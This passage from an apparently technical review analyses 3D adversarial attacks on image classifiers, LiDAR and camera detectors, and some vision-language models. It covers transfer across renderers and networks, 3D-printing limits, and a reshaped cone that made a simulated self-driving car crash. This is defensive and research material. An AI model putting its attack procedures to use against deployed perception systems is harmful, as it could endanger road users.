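| Aeroplane | 65.2% | 67.1% |
| Bicycle | 69.1% | 83.3% |
| Boat | 66.7% | 39.6% |
| Bottle | 63.0% | 76.9% |
| Chair | 37.1% | 32.1% |
| Dining table | 70.3% | 75.0% |
| Sofa | 47.9% | 52.3% |
| Average | 59.8% | 60.9% |

The 32.1% for "chair" is the rate for aeroplanes, bottles and other objects that the attacker altered to be labelled "chair", not for altered chairs.

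The test has no control, because the researchers do not report how often the classifiers mislabelled the unaltered meshes in Mitsuba. They had chosen cameras and lights under which both classifiers were right, but had checked this only with the simple renderer. Some of the errors in Mitsuba might therefore come from shadows alone.

The table shows that the change of renderer cannot explain all the errors. If it did, the attacker's target label would not affect the result for a given object, camera and light, and the rows would differ only because each leaves out its own target class. With seven classes of equal size, leaving out a different class can change the average by at most one sixth, or 17 percentage points. The highest and lowest rates are 33 points apart for DenseNet and 51 points apart for Inception-v3. If this test used all the meshes from the main test, the altered shapes must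 have caused a good part of the errors.

The researchers report that the attacker's chosen label "barely transfers", although the same meshes had produced it almost every time in the simple renderer. This is understandable because the shading changes seem so faint. By the earlier estimate, they are typically below one grey level, while in the worked example a shadow darkens a face at 45 degrees to the lamp by 126 levels. A disturbed pattern may still keep the correct label from scoring highest, but making "bicycle" score higher than 999 other categories takes a much more exact pattern.

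An adversarial object can keep its chosen label in a new renderer if the attack allows for variation from the start and is also allowed to change colours. Huang and colleagues optimised their TT3D objects in the renderer nvdiffrast, then rendered them in Blender and MeshLab. On ResNet-101, the success rate fell from 89.0% to 83.9% in Blender and 60.7% in MeshLab. On DenseNet-121, it fell from 96.7% to 88.8% and 74.7%. Huang and colleagues describe this as "no significant performance degradation", which is reasonable for Blender but not for MeshLab, where the rates fell by 28 and 22 points. Most of these objects' effect comes from colour, so the results do not show that a shape change alone would survive a new renderer as well.

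### When the camera and light are unknown

An attacker who wants a chosen label in a photorealistic scene can try to reconstruct the scene's camera and light first. Xiao and colleagues do this when the final renderer supplies no gradients and its settings are hidden. The attacker does have the unaltered mesh S, one photorealistic picture I of it in the scene, a mask M that marks the pixels the object covers, and full access to the network. The procedure has four steps:

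1. **Fit the camera to the outline.** The attacker adjusts the camera P in the simple renderer until the object's silhouette matches the mask, by minimising ‖R_mask(S; P) − M‖². Light plays no part here, because a silhouette is the same in any light.
2. **Fit the light.** With the estimated camera fixed, the attacker adjusts five lamps and an ambient light to minimise ‖M ∘ (R(S; P, L) − I)‖². The symbol ∘ multiplies pixel by pixel, so only pixels on the object count.
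3. **Optimise the shape with random variation.** The attacker runs the usual attack in the simple renderer but slightly changes the estimated camera and light at random during the optimisation. It continues until the network gives the desired result with high confidence.
4. **Test in the original scene.** Mitsuba renders the altered mesh with the true camera and light, and the attacker feeds that picture to the network.

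The estimates of the camera position and the light can both be wrong. A plain bottle has the same outline from every azimuth, so the camera estimate might be off by half a turn, and the attack would then dent the side that the real camera cannot see. The light estimate can never be exact, because shadows and reflections make the light vary from place to place in the photorealistic scene, while the simple renderer uses the same lamps everywhere. The random variation in the third step is meant to keep the shape effective despite such errors.

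Xiao and colleagues show one success on a classifier and one on a detector. For the classifier, they placed an aeroplane mesh in an outdoor scene lit by the sky, and altering the mesh changed the label of the Mitsuba render from "airliner" to the target, "hammerhead". For the detector, they put the Stanford Bunny into an existing indoor scene and reshaped it so that YOLOv3 no longer detected the leftmost chair. Control pictures contain the unaltered bunny.

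The "hammerhead" result is notable because chosen labels had hardly transferred when the researchers simply rendered the old meshes in Mitsuba. Fitting the light and adding random variation may explain the difference, but so may the choice of target. "Hammerhead" is not one of the seven classes from the main test, and a shark with a wide head and side fins looks somewhat like an aeroplane. Xiao's group had criticised Liu's group for using target labels that seemed close to the true ones, and the same doubt applies here.

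They do not report how many scenes or targets they tried. Even if each demonstration succeeded on the first attempt, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5% at the 95% confidence level. Running the procedure on a hundred scenes, with and without the random variation, would show how reliable it is and which step matters.

Later work has tried to remove the need for such estimates. Phute and colleagues built UNDREAM to optimise objects inside a simulated scene. It could be used to repeat the Mitsuba tests on a larger scale, but a working tool is not evidence that small shape changes transfer.

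### Other networks

An attacker without access to the target network can optimise a shape on a different one and hope that both make the same mistake. Liu and colleagues tested 5,000 adversarial examples, optimised against ResNet, on four other classifiers:

| Network tested | Altered shape | Altered light |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 70.3% | 81.2% |
| SqueezeNet | 71.1% | 78.6% |
| VGG | 58.9% | 65.0% |
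| DenseNet | 40.1% | 43.5% |

These rates are higher than those for new viewpoints, but they probably include many ordinary errors. Liu and colleagues chose cameras and backgrounds that gave a correct label at the start, but do not say whether the other four networks also labelled the originals correctly. The rates follow the order one would expect if weaker networks often mislabelled the unaltered renderings too. AlexNet, from 2012, is the oldest of the four and among the least accurate. SqueezeNet, which was designed only to match AlexNet's accuracy with far fewer parameters, has an almost identical rate for altered shapes. DenseNet, the most accurate, has the lowest rate.

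DenseNet's smallest version mislabels 25% of ImageNet photographs. If DenseNet mislabelled the same share of the unaltered renderings, and the alterations never corrected an error, the altered shapes would account for only about 15 of the 40 percentage points. The 504 renderings from *MeshAdv* would avoid this problem, because both DenseNet and Inception-v3 labelled all of them correctly before the attack. An experimenter could measure transfer by showing the meshes optimised on one of these networks to the other. Xiao and colleagues do not report that test.

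Attacks that aim for a chosen label transfer to other networks far less often. Huang and colleagues tested their extended version of the *MeshAdv* attack on networks it had not been optimised for. Objects optimised on ResNet-101 produced the target label in 0.8% to 8.7% of pictures, with the highest rate on ResNet-152, a deeper network of the same design. For objects optimised on DenseNet-121, the range was 1.1% to 3.9%. The attack could change colours without limit as well as move vertices, so a smooth change of shape alone would probably produce the target label less often.

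Huang and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to overfitting. With thousands of vertices to adjust separately, the optimiser can find a pattern that exploits details of one network. TT3D instead changes colours through the parameters of a radiance field, which links the colours of neighbouring points. Its objects transferred much better. Those optimised on ResNet-101 produced the target label in 52% to 89% of pictures on the other networks.

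TT3D's rate on unseen networks was slightly higher when it moved the vertices as well as changing the colours. This was true in all 20 comparisons. On average, the rate rose from 61.1% to 65.4% for objects optimised on ResNet-101 and from 44.7% to 51.1% for those optimised on DenseNet-121.

### Vision transformers and vision-language models

Two of the unseen networks in that comparison are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and let every patch draw on information from the others. These results are the closest available evidence on how changes of shape affect newer classifiers:

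| Optimised on | Tested on | Colour only | Colour and shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Swin-B | 64.4% | 69.8% |
| ResNet-101 | ViT-B/16 | 54.5% | 55.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | Swin-B | 47.6% | 55.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 | 35.6% | 36.5% |

The shape changes added 5 to 8 points on Swin-B and about 1 point on ViT-B/16. The 1-point difference is too small to show much, especially since the rates are averages over only 100 objects. The table also doesn't show how well an attack would work with shapes optimised directly against a transformer.

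Huang and colleagues also tested the altered objects, shown on a white background, on two vision-language models. Grounding DINO, a detector that takes the names of objects as text, detected the target label with a score above 0.5 in 76.9% of tests. BLIP, which writes captions, mentioned the target in 32.3% of 300 captions. The caption test is more convincing because a model that writes freely is unlikely to mention an arbitrary wrong object. A detector given an object's name and an empty background may report that object too readily, and there is no rate for unaltered objects to compare with. Both tests used objects altered in both colour and shape.

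More recent studies have moved towards newer models but have not filled this gap. The survey by Hull and colleagues lists the transformers ViT and DeiT among the targets for future attacks. Wang and colleagues fooled transformers with shapes, but these were flat outlines designed from scratch. Cui and colleagues attacked BEVFormer, a camera-only detector built on transformers, but changed only the colour of the traffic cone.

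*3D FaceShell* (2026) is similar in method. It optimises a perturbation of a 3D face avatar over several rendered views, against the visual encoders of several vision-language models at once. It also simulates 8-bit image rounding during the optimisation, which would be a useful addition to the tests in *MeshAdv*. But it aims to change the attributes that the models identify in a face, and it does not measure the effect of small mesh displacements on their own. *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) limits how far an attack may deform an object, but it attacks models built for 3D input, while the networks in *MeshAdv* take only rendered images.

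None of these studies moves a mesh's vertices slightly, keeps its colours unchanged, and tests a vision transformer or a vision-language model on the rendering. That experiment appears to be missing from work published in 2025 and 2026, so there seem to be no results for the image models now in common use to compare with the near-perfect success rates on DenseNet and Inception-v3.

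## Printed objects, and sensors that measure shape

Every result in *MeshAdv* comes from a rendering. Xiao and colleagues call their adversarial examples "physically possible", since a mesh describes an object that someone could make, but they did not print one. The changes that fooled DenseNet and Inception-v3 are so small that an ordinary 3D printer would probably lose most of them. Researchers who did print adversarial shapes allowed much larger changes and ran some of their tests on sensors that measure distance, which shading hardly affects.

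### From model units to millimetres

The meshes in *MeshAdv* span −1 to 1, so on a printed copy 200 mm wide, one unit is 100 mm. The displacement of 0.0007 from the earlier worked example, which tilts a small triangle by 2 degrees, becomes 0.07 mm. The cap of 0.002 that Liu and colleagues set for their comparison with random shapes becomes 0.2 mm.

For comparison, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, printed a small traffic cone with a precision of 0.38 mm. "Precision" could mean the thickness of a printed layer or the error in a dimension, but in either case 0.38 mm is more than five times the displacement of 0.07 mm and almost twice the cap of 0.2 mm. Finer printers exist, and printing a larger copy also makes the displacements larger. A displacement of 0.0007 reaches 0.38 mm when the copy is about 1.1 m wide, and the cap of 0.002 reaches it at 38 cm.

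What matters for shading is how a printing error changes the slope of the surface. If the whole copy comes out 0.38 mm too wide, the slopes stay almost the same. But if one corner of a triangle 2 mm high ends up 0.38 mm too high, the triangle tilts by 11 degrees. The same error spread over 20 mm tilts the surface by only 1.1 degrees:

| Intended change on a copy 200 mm wide | Displacement needed | Tilt caused by an error of 0.38 mm |
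|---|---|---|
| Triangle 2 mm high, tilted by 2° | 0.07 mm | 11° |
| Patch 20 mm wide, tilted by 2° | 0.7 mm | 1.1° |
| Patch 20 mm wide, tilted by 0.2° | 0.07 mm | 1.1° |

A printer with this precision could therefore reproduce a broad tilt of 2 degrees, but not a fine ripple with the same tilt. The last row is closest to the published attacks, since the earlier estimate of the typical tilt for DenseNet was about 0.2 degrees. At that size, even a broad change is smaller than the printing error.

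### Finish, gloss and camera noise

Many printers build an object in flat layers, so a gentle slope is printed as a series of steps. With layers 0.1 mm thick, a surface at 2 degrees to the horizontal has steps 2.9 mm wide. If the printed object spans 200 pixels in a photograph, each step is about three pixels wide, and the network's input shows bands where the mesh had an even slope. Sanding removes the steps, but it also removes dents of similar depth.

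Tilting a glossy face by 2 degrees turns a reflected ray by 4 degrees, which can move a highlight onto or off that face, depending on the camera's position. On the matte surfaces in *MeshAdv*, a tilt changes the brightness equally for every camera position. Highlights can also cause errors unrelated to the attack, so a fair test needs an unaltered copy from the same printer with the same finish.

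Camera noise is probably less harmful to the attack than printing errors. If each pixel varies at random by 2 grey levels between photographs, the noise hides a change of half a level in any single pixel. But if the noise is independent between pixels, the average over a patch of 20 × 20 pixels varies by only 0.1 of a level, so the network can still detect a broad change in shading. Noise also makes rounding to whole grey levels less of a problem, because a faint change then alters how many pixels round up. A printing error, unlike noise, is the same in every photograph.

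### A cone that has to escape two sensors

Cao and colleagues, who include four of the five *MeshAdv* researchers, attacked driving systems that combine a camera with LiDAR, which measures distances from reflected laser pulses. Combining the two should make a system harder to fool, because one sensor can detect what the other misses. Paint changes the camera's picture but hardly affects the measured distances, whereas a new shape changes both. The researchers deliberately changed only the shape, not the colour, and produced the camera images with the same differentiable renderer as *MeshAdv*.

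The attack was first tested digitally, by inserting a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car each into 100 recorded road scenes, 7 m ahead of the vehicle. No vertex could move more than 2 cm along any axis. An attack succeeded only if the camera network and the LiDAR network both missed the object. Attacks succeeded in all 100 scenes with the cone and the bench, and in 91 to 97 with the toy car, depending on the networks.

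YOLOv3, one of the two camera networks, missed the reshaped bench in every scene. This is far more evidence about YOLOv3 than the few pictures in *MeshAdv* provide, though here the shape change hides the altered object itself rather than a neighbouring one. However, in a later test, Cao and colleagues count an unaltered object as detected if either sensor detects it. If they did so here too, YOLOv3 may already have missed the unaltered bench in some scenes.

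The changes are much larger than those in the classifier tests. The cone is 1 m high, so on a mesh that spans −1 to 1 the cap of 2 cm would be 0.04, which is 20 times Liu's cap. The attack also used nearly all of its allowance. Vertices moved 3.3 cm on average, and the most that three axes of 2 cm permit is 3.5 cm. With smaller caps it succeeded less often:

| Cap per axis | Cap on a mesh spanning −1 to 1 | Cone missed by both networks |
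|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 0.04 | 100% |
| 1 cm | 0.02 | 93% |
| 0.5 cm | 0.01 | 76% |

The 105 people surveyed found the reshaped cone as innocent as the original and less suspicious than some ordinary broken cones. Avoiding suspicion is a weaker standard than being unnoticeable, because a cone can look battered without seeming suspicious.

The study also includes a random control, which *MeshAdv* lacks. When Cao and colleagues moved the vertices at random by about the same average distance, both networks missed the cone in only 8% of scenes. Independent random movements also make a rougher surface than a smoothed attack, so neither the size of the change nor its roughness explains the attack's 100% success rate.

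The cone kept its effect at distances from 5 to 35 m. Its success rate was about 96% when the optimisation covered many positions and about 80% when it did not. The cone was never more than 10 cm from the centre of the lane, which changes the direction to it by only about 1 degree even at 5 m. Cao and colleagues present the result as robustness to "positions and angles", but they tested only a vehicle's approach along its lane, not views from the side, where the shapes in *MeshAdv* began to fail.

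### What happened after printing

Cao and colleagues ran two physical tests. In the first, they printed an adversarial cube 75 cm wide and drove a car with a LiDAR sensor around it on a real road. They used an older version of the detection network from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The network detected a plain box of the same size in 84 of 99 frames and the adversarial cube in 1 of 108.

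The difference is far too big to be chance, but it comes from one object. Successive frames from one drive also resemble each other, so the 108 frames amount to far fewer than 108 separate trials. Apollo's LiDAR networks also use the strength of the reflected light, so some of the effect might come from the material if the plain box and the printed cube had different surfaces. Testing a plain cube from the same printer would have ruled this out. The test did not involve a camera network.

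*Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, also describes a full-size printed object and a drive with a LiDAR sensor and dashboard cameras. Cao and colleagues say they ran their road test early in their project, so the two papers may well describe the same experiment, and the earlier one should not count as independent confirmation.

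The researchers no longer had access to the car for the second test, so they built a miniature road in the laboratory. They printed a plain cone and an adversarial one, each about 15 cm high, and recorded both with a phone camera and a smaller LiDAR sensor at 20 positions. The system detected the plain cone at 19 positions and the adversarial one at two.

This is the most direct evidence that a printed shape change can make an image network fail. The cone is close in size to the 200 mm object in the earlier arithmetic, but its changes are much easier to print. If the researchers kept the 2 cm limit and scaled it down with the cone, vertices could move up to 3 mm along each axis, about eight times the printer's precision. In a picture 200 pixels high, that movement can shift the outline by four pixels, so the test does not show whether faint shading survives printing.

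The camera's part in the result is also uncertain. With an older LiDAR network and the same camera network, the system detected the plain cone at only 16 of the 20 positions. If one sensor was enough to detect the cone, and the camera pictures were the same, the camera network must have missed the plain cone at the other four. Separate results for each sensor would show how much of the effect came from the reshaping. All the positions lay within a 6 × 6 cm square, so the camera's view of the cone changed little.

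Cao and colleagues did not test the complete attack on a real self-driving car because of cost and safety. In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the adversarial cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the plain cone in all 100. The software in these tests combines the two sensors' results by fixed rules. The method could also be applied to systems in which a network learns to combine them, but Cao and colleagues left testing this to future work.

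### Why a laser scanner is a different target

A LiDAR network receives a point cloud, a list of positions where laser pulses hit a surface. If an attacker moves a patch of surface 2 cm towards the sensor, the measured points also move about 2 cm. The sensor measures these positions directly, so they don't depend on lighting or shading, and a change that works by day should also work at night. Some networks also use the strength of the reflected light, which does depend on the surface and its angle.

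The sensor limits how fine a useful change can be. If neighbouring beams are 0.4 degrees apart, they hit a surface 7 m away at points 5 cm apart, and one 30 m away at points 21 cm apart. The sensor misses a dent that lies between two points. Each measured distance also contains some error. If readings vary at random by 2 cm, the attacker's 0.07 mm dent is about 300 times smaller than that variation. Reducing the random error to the size of the dent would require averaging roughly 80,000 readings, while a 2 cm change stands out after a handful.

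Many LiDAR networks then sort the points into a grid of cells and use features such as the number of points in each cell or their greatest height. These features can change abruptly when a point crosses a cell border, but may change little when it moves within a cell. A similar jump occurs in rendering when the edge of a triangle passes the centre of a pixel. To obtain gradients, Cao and colleagues also had to replace the jump at cell borders with a smooth approximation.

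The shapes that fool LiDAR detectors can be coarse. In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) simulated an object on the roof of a car that makes the detector miss the car underneath. They began with a rounded mesh of 162 vertices, roughly 20 cm apart, and let it take any shape within a box 1.4 m wide and 1 m high. One shape had to work for every car in the KITTI collection of road recordings. Of the cars each detector had found before, it hid 77.3% from PIXOR, 57.5% from PointPillar and 32.3% from PointRCNN. The starting shape was just as big but had little effect.

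PointRCNN was hardest to fool near the sensor, where a car reflects the most laser pulses. Tu and colleagues suggest this is because PointRCNN proposes a box for every point, so the attacker has to suppress many more boxes on a nearby car. When they changed how PIXOR encodes the points and left the rest of the network almost unchanged, the attack became much weaker. How a network represents geometry can therefore matter as much as the number of points.

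They also altered models of everyday objects, moving each vertex by no more than 3 cm. A network that classifies point clouds still recognised the altered objects. On PIXOR, the share of cars that disappeared rose in all six cases:

| Object on the roof | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Couch | 23.3% | 68.6% |
| Canoe | 26.9% | 59.5% |
| Cabinet | 20.7% | 54.1% |
| Table | 18.9% | 48.0% |
| Bike | 19.6% | 32.4% |
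| Chair | 14.1% | 23.3% |

The change of shape may not explain the whole increase, because the optimiser could also turn each object freely and shift it by up to 10 cm. Turning and shifting the unaltered couch in the same way would separate the two effects. A car also counted as missed if the detector reported it with a badly fitting box, and an ordinary couch may cause some of these errors by making the car look taller or longer to the sensor. Tu and colleagues state that an attacker could print such a mesh, but their tests are digital.

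*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2021) is a follow-up study that adds a camera. The rooftop object changes colour as well as shape, and the detector uses a network to combine camera and LiDAR data. On KITTI, the attack succeeded in 34.7% of cases when it targeted both sensors, 28.4% when it targeted only the camera branch, and 10.1% when it targeted only the LiDAR branch. A random mesh succeeded in 7.6% of cases. The researchers attribute the vulnerability mainly to the image features, which is consistent with these results. However, the camera attack could use both colour and shape, so its success rate does not measure the effect of shape alone on the camera branch.

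This seems to conflict with the near-perfect results of Cao and colleagues, who used no colour, but the tasks differ. Cao's cone has to hide only itself and can be shaped for a particular road, while the rooftop object has to hide any car it sits on, in any scene.

### Language models that take point clouds

Newer models that describe 3D objects in words also take point clouds as input. *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models* reports digital attacks on two that answer questions about a point cloud, PointLLM and GPT4Point. The attacks produced a wrong category in 69.7% to 93.7% of cases, depending on the model, method and dataset, but a category chosen in advance in only 12.1% to 20.8%. The first range may include mistakes the model would have made without an attack, because the study counts any wrong category as a success, even if the model was already wrong.

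Even these attacks moved points much further than was probably necessary for the meshes in *MeshAdv*. The study measures the greatest distance from a point in one cloud to the nearest point in the other. If the clouds also span −1 to 1, that distance on an object 200 mm wide would be 3 to 13 mm when any wrong category counts as success, and 19 to 31 mm when the attack targets a chosen one. A printer could easily reproduce changes of that size, but the attack edits the points directly, and scanning a solid surface might never produce such a cloud. Forcing neighbouring points to move together, as they would on a smooth object, cut the success rate for chosen categories by about a third to a half.

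### What still rests on renderings

Recent work on physical attacks contains little about small shape changes meant to fool cameras. The review in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) lists mostly painted or patterned surfaces for attacks on ordinary cameras, and mentions printed geometric shapes only for LiDAR. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, cites AE-Morpher, a 2024 method for making adversarial objects more reliable against LiDAR in the physical world. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) uses 3D objects, including a dog and a duck, to attack camera-guided robots, but appears to optimise their surface and keep their shape fixed.

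The physical and digital tests in the two main lines of work compare as follows:

| Study | What changed | Size of the change | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Shape, in the tests discussed here | Typical tilt perhaps 0.2° | Renderings |
| Cao and colleagues, cone | Shape | Up to 2 cm per axis on 1 m | Digital road scenes |
| Cao and colleagues, cube | Shape | Cube 75 cm wide | Real road, LiDAR only |
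| Cao and colleagues, small cone | Shape | Probably up to 3 mm per axis on 15 cm | Miniature road, camera and LiDAR |
| Tu and colleagues, 2020 | Shape | Free within a box, or up to 3 cm | Simulated LiDAR |
| Tu and colleagues, 2021 | Shape and colour | Free within a box | Simulated camera and LiDAR |

Physical tests support the claim that a printed shape can evade a LiDAR detector on a real road, but they covered only one cube and one older network. They also support the claim that a reshaped cone can evade a camera and a LiDAR sensor together, but only in miniature and at close range. The claim that a full-size cone would make a self-driving car crash relies on simulation, as do all the results for the rooftop objects.

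None of these studies tested the networks in *MeshAdv* on photographs of printed adversarial objects, such as an aeroplane meant to make DenseNet classify it as a bicycle or a bunny meant to make YOLOv3 miss a table. Any conclusion about how those networks would respond to physical objects is therefore extrapolation. The printing arithmetic suggests that a small copy of an average *MeshAdv* shape would fail to fool the networks, but the same attack with changes of several millimetres might work. An experimenter could test this by printing an original, an adversarial copy and a randomly dented copy of equal roughness at several sizes of change, giving them the same matte finish, and photographing all three from the same positions.

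## How shape attacks compare with altered pixels, painted surfaces and changed poses

An attacker who can edit a picture directly can reproduce any image that a shape attacker can create, because the renderer turns the altered mesh into pixels. Most small changes to a picture, however, match no change of shape. Pixel attacks should therefore succeed at least as often as shape attacks that change the picture by the same amount. An attacker who can change an object's paint or pose can also produce effects that a slight dent cannot, such as a black stripe on a wing or a bus lying on its roof.

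### Pixels and surface directions on the same pictures

Zeng and colleagues compared several kinds of attack on the same pictures. They took two classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs, AlexNet and ResNet-34, and trained them further on renderings of models from ShapeNet, a collection of objects in 55 categories. To test the attacks, they chose renderings that ResNet-34 classified correctly with high confidence and dropped those that AlexNet got wrong, which left 233. Any wrong label counted as a success.

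Their renderer let them change the normal map (the surface direction at each pixel), the light, or the material, which determines how the surface reflects light. To put all the attacks on one scale, they measured the change in the picture itself:

change = √(average over all pixels of Δred² + Δgreen² + Δblue²)

Here each colour value runs from 0 to 1. The table gives the change in thousandths:

| What the attacker changed | AlexNet: success | AlexNet: change | ResNet-34: success | ResNet-34: change |
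|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100% | 5.7 | 99.57% | 5.1 |
| Surface directions | 89.27% | 10.8 | 88.41% | 9.3 |
| Light | 29.61% | 25.8 | 14.16% | 29.3 |
| Material | 18.88% | 25.8 | 3.43% | 55.2 |
| Directions, light and material | 94.42% | 18.1 | 94.85% | 16.4 |

If the three colours change equally, 5.1 thousandths is about 0.75 grey levels and 9.3 thousandths is about 1.4. Attacks on the surface directions failed about one time in nine and changed the picture almost twice as much as pixel attacks did. The difference is probably larger on the object itself. The average covers the whole picture, but new surface directions change only the pixels that show the object, while a pixel attack can also change the background. If the object fills a quarter of the picture, an average of 1.4 grey levels means 2.7 levels on the object.

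Changing the lighting or material worked much less well than changing the surface normals. Zeng and colleagues point out that one entry of the normal map affects only a small spot, whereas a change to a lamp or material alters many pixels at once. Changing all three together fooled ResNet-34 on 221 pictures, compared with 206 for normals alone, but it altered the pictures more.

The order was the same in a different task, where a network answers questions about scenes of simple solids. Pixel attacks caused a wrong answer in 96.33% of cases with a change of 0.0021. Attacks on surface directions succeeded in 83.67% of cases and needed a change more than three times as large.

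Another test used the graphics program Blender and left the surface alone. The attacker could adjust 14 numbers, five for the light and three each for the object's rotation, position and colour. Out of 102 pictures, pixel attacks fooled AlexNet on 99 and ResNet-34 on all 102. Attacks on pose, colour and light with the same number of steps fooled AlexNet on 14 and ResNet-34 on 6. The attack's loss penalised changes to the picture, which matters a great deal because turning an object by a few degrees moves its outline and changes many pixels strongly. The penalty therefore rules out most turns.

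### Trying to rebuild a pixel attack in 3D

Zeng and colleagues also started from pictures that a pixel attack had already altered, and searched for surface directions, light and material that would render to the same pictures. For AlexNet, the search hardly reduced the difference between the rendered and altered pictures, although they tried three step sizes and two optimisers. AlexNet gave the rendered picture the same wrong label in only eight cases, and returned to the correct label in the vast majority of the others. If they tried all 233 pictures, eight is about 3%. They propose this kind of re-rendering as a possible defence.

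The search fails partly because tilting a grey surface under white light raises or lowers red, green and blue together, so no tilt can make one pixel slightly greener than its neighbour. Tilting a surface also can't change the background. But a difference that hardly falls may also mean that the search got stuck. Zeng and colleagues don't settle whether no matching scenes exist or their method failed to find them.

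Repainting every point of an object's surface separately corresponds to a pixel attack, at least within the object's part of the image. Pixel attacks are therefore closer to painted patterns than to changes of shape.

### Why *MeshAdv* had a higher success rate

The shape attacks in *MeshAdv*, by Xiao and colleagues, succeeded almost 100% of the time at producing chosen labels, which is harder than producing any wrong label. A mesh gives the attacker less freedom than a normal map, which need not match any solid object, and pixels give more freedom than either. If freedom alone decided the outcome, *MeshAdv* should have done worse than Zeng's attack on normal maps.

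Zeng and colleagues limited their search to 120 steps and used only the sign of each gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower a number but not how much that number matters. Xiao and colleagues ran five rounds of 1,000 steps with the Adam optimiser, over 40 times as many. Zeng and colleagues observe that their attacks on the scene progressed much more slowly than those on pixels, and they expect a more powerful optimiser to find more adversarial examples.

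The studies also limited the changes differently. Zeng and colleagues let no pixel value change by more than 18 grey levels, while Xiao and colleagues penalised roughness and adjusted the penalty's weight during the search. The cap had little direct effect when the attack changed surface directions on ResNet-34, where the program cut back an average of only 6.3 pixels out of about 200,000. It did slow the attack indirectly, because Zeng and colleagues kept the steps small to avoid reaching it.

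Zeng's networks were also better prepared, since they were trained on renderings and ResNet-34 classified the chosen pictures with high confidence. Xiao and colleagues used DenseNet and Inception-v3, which were trained on photographs, and required only that both label the original rendering correctly.

These differences could easily account for 11 percentage points, so Zeng's lower rate is weak evidence of a limit on what shading can do. Running the 5,000-step search from *MeshAdv* on Zeng's networks and pictures could test this.

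### How many numbers the attacker controls

A colour picture for Inception-v3 has 299 × 299 pixels and so 268,203 colour values. The other attacks have far fewer numbers to work with:

| What the attacker changes | Numbers to choose |
|---|---|
| Every pixel of the picture | 268,203 |
| Colours of 20,000 triangles | 60,000, about half of them out of view |
| Positions of 10,000 vertices | 30,000, about half of them out of view |
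| Light, colour and pose in Zeng's Blender test | 14 |
| Rotation and position of a rigid object | 6 |

Even 30,000 overstates how many numbers a shape attacker can usefully change. On a nearly flat part of the surface, only movement in or out changes the shading, so each visible vertex has about one useful direction. That leaves roughly 5,000 numbers that affect shading, plus the movements that shift the outline.

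The number of values an attacker can change matters most when each change must stay small, because the attacker then needs many tiny effects to add up. Without that limit, six values are enough, as the pose tests below show.

### How researchers test each attack

Research on pixels has a common rule for what counts as a small change. A survey by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, writes the attacker's problem as

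maximise D(F(x), F(x + δ)) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where x is the picture, δ the change, F the network and D the difference between its two outputs. The limit ε is often the largest permitted change in any colour value. In the survey's example, ε is 4/255, or four grey levels. The classifier VGG-19 is 98.23% confident that the original shows a robin, and gives a wrong label after the attack. Two groups that use the same ε, network and pictures can compare their success rates directly.

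Shape attacks have no shared limit on how much a shape can change. Each group chose its own penalty or cap, as well as its own objects and cameras. Few studies compare the methods with each other, though Huang and colleagues compared TT3D with an extended version of *MeshAdv*.

Researchers have also done more work on defences against pixel attacks. In 2017, Zeng and colleagues already described a contest in which some researchers built defences and others designed attacks to break them. In 2024, Hull and colleagues still listed robust defences and physical plausibility among the priorities for future work on attacks through differentiable renderers.

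The 504 renderings from *MeshAdv* would make a reasonable start for a shared test of shape attacks, if every attack had to stay within the same limits on displacement and roughness. Researchers could then use Zeng's measure of image change to compare shape attacks with attacks on pixels and paint. The measure would not work for pose, because turning a chair changes thousands of pixels without making the chair look tampered with.

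### Painted surfaces under one camera

Xiao and colleagues attacked surface colour on the same 504 renderings as shape. They gave each triangle its own red, green and blue value and left the vertices in place:

| Target class | DenseNet: shape | DenseNet: colour | Inception-v3: shape | Inception-v3: colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All six | 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
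| Hardest | 100% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 100% |

About seven shape attacks failed on Inception-v3 and none on DenseNet, while about seven colour attacks failed on DenseNet and none on Inception-v3. If one network were harder to fool, it should account for the failures in both tests. The pattern therefore supports the earlier suggestion that the failures are due to the search.

For the average target, the root-mean-square change of colour was 0.011 on DenseNet and 0.013 on Inception-v3. For the easiest target it was about 0.004 on both networks, and for the hardest it was 0.026 on DenseNet and 0.032 on Inception-v3. A change of 0.011 equals 1.6 grey levels if all three colours change equally, or 2.8 if only one does. This attack applies its smoothness penalty to the rendered picture, so hidden triangles have no gradient. If half the triangles are hidden and keep their colour, the visible ones change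 by 2.3 to 4.0 levels.

The earlier estimate for shape on DenseNet was much lower, at most 0.4 grey levels for a typical face. A lower figure makes sense because the penalty on shape limits the strength of the shading. The penalty on colour acts only on differences between neighbouring pixels, so a strong pattern that changes gradually incurs little penalty. The gap is therefore not evidence that a network is more sensitive to shape than to colour.

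### Why paint has the advantage once the camera or light moves

Paint can produce far more contrast than a slight dent. If a face is at 45 degrees to a lamp of strength 0.7, with ambient light of 0.3, halving its colour value halves its brightness. Getting the same effect by changing the shape requires tilting the face another 37 degrees away from the lamp, which is a large change.

Changes in lighting also affect a painted pattern less than the shading of a dent. A patch with half the colour value of its neighbour looks half as bright under any lamp if both face the same way, whereas a dent's shading can reverse or vanish.

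These advantages help explain why Huang and colleagues could make objects that fooled the model from random viewpoints by changing colour, but hardly ever by changing shape alone. In the best-known demonstration, which is older, Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a patterned turtle that the classifier labelled "rifle". The turtle's shape was ordinary, and the pattern alone caused the error.

### Recent textures on cars, robots' objects and clothing

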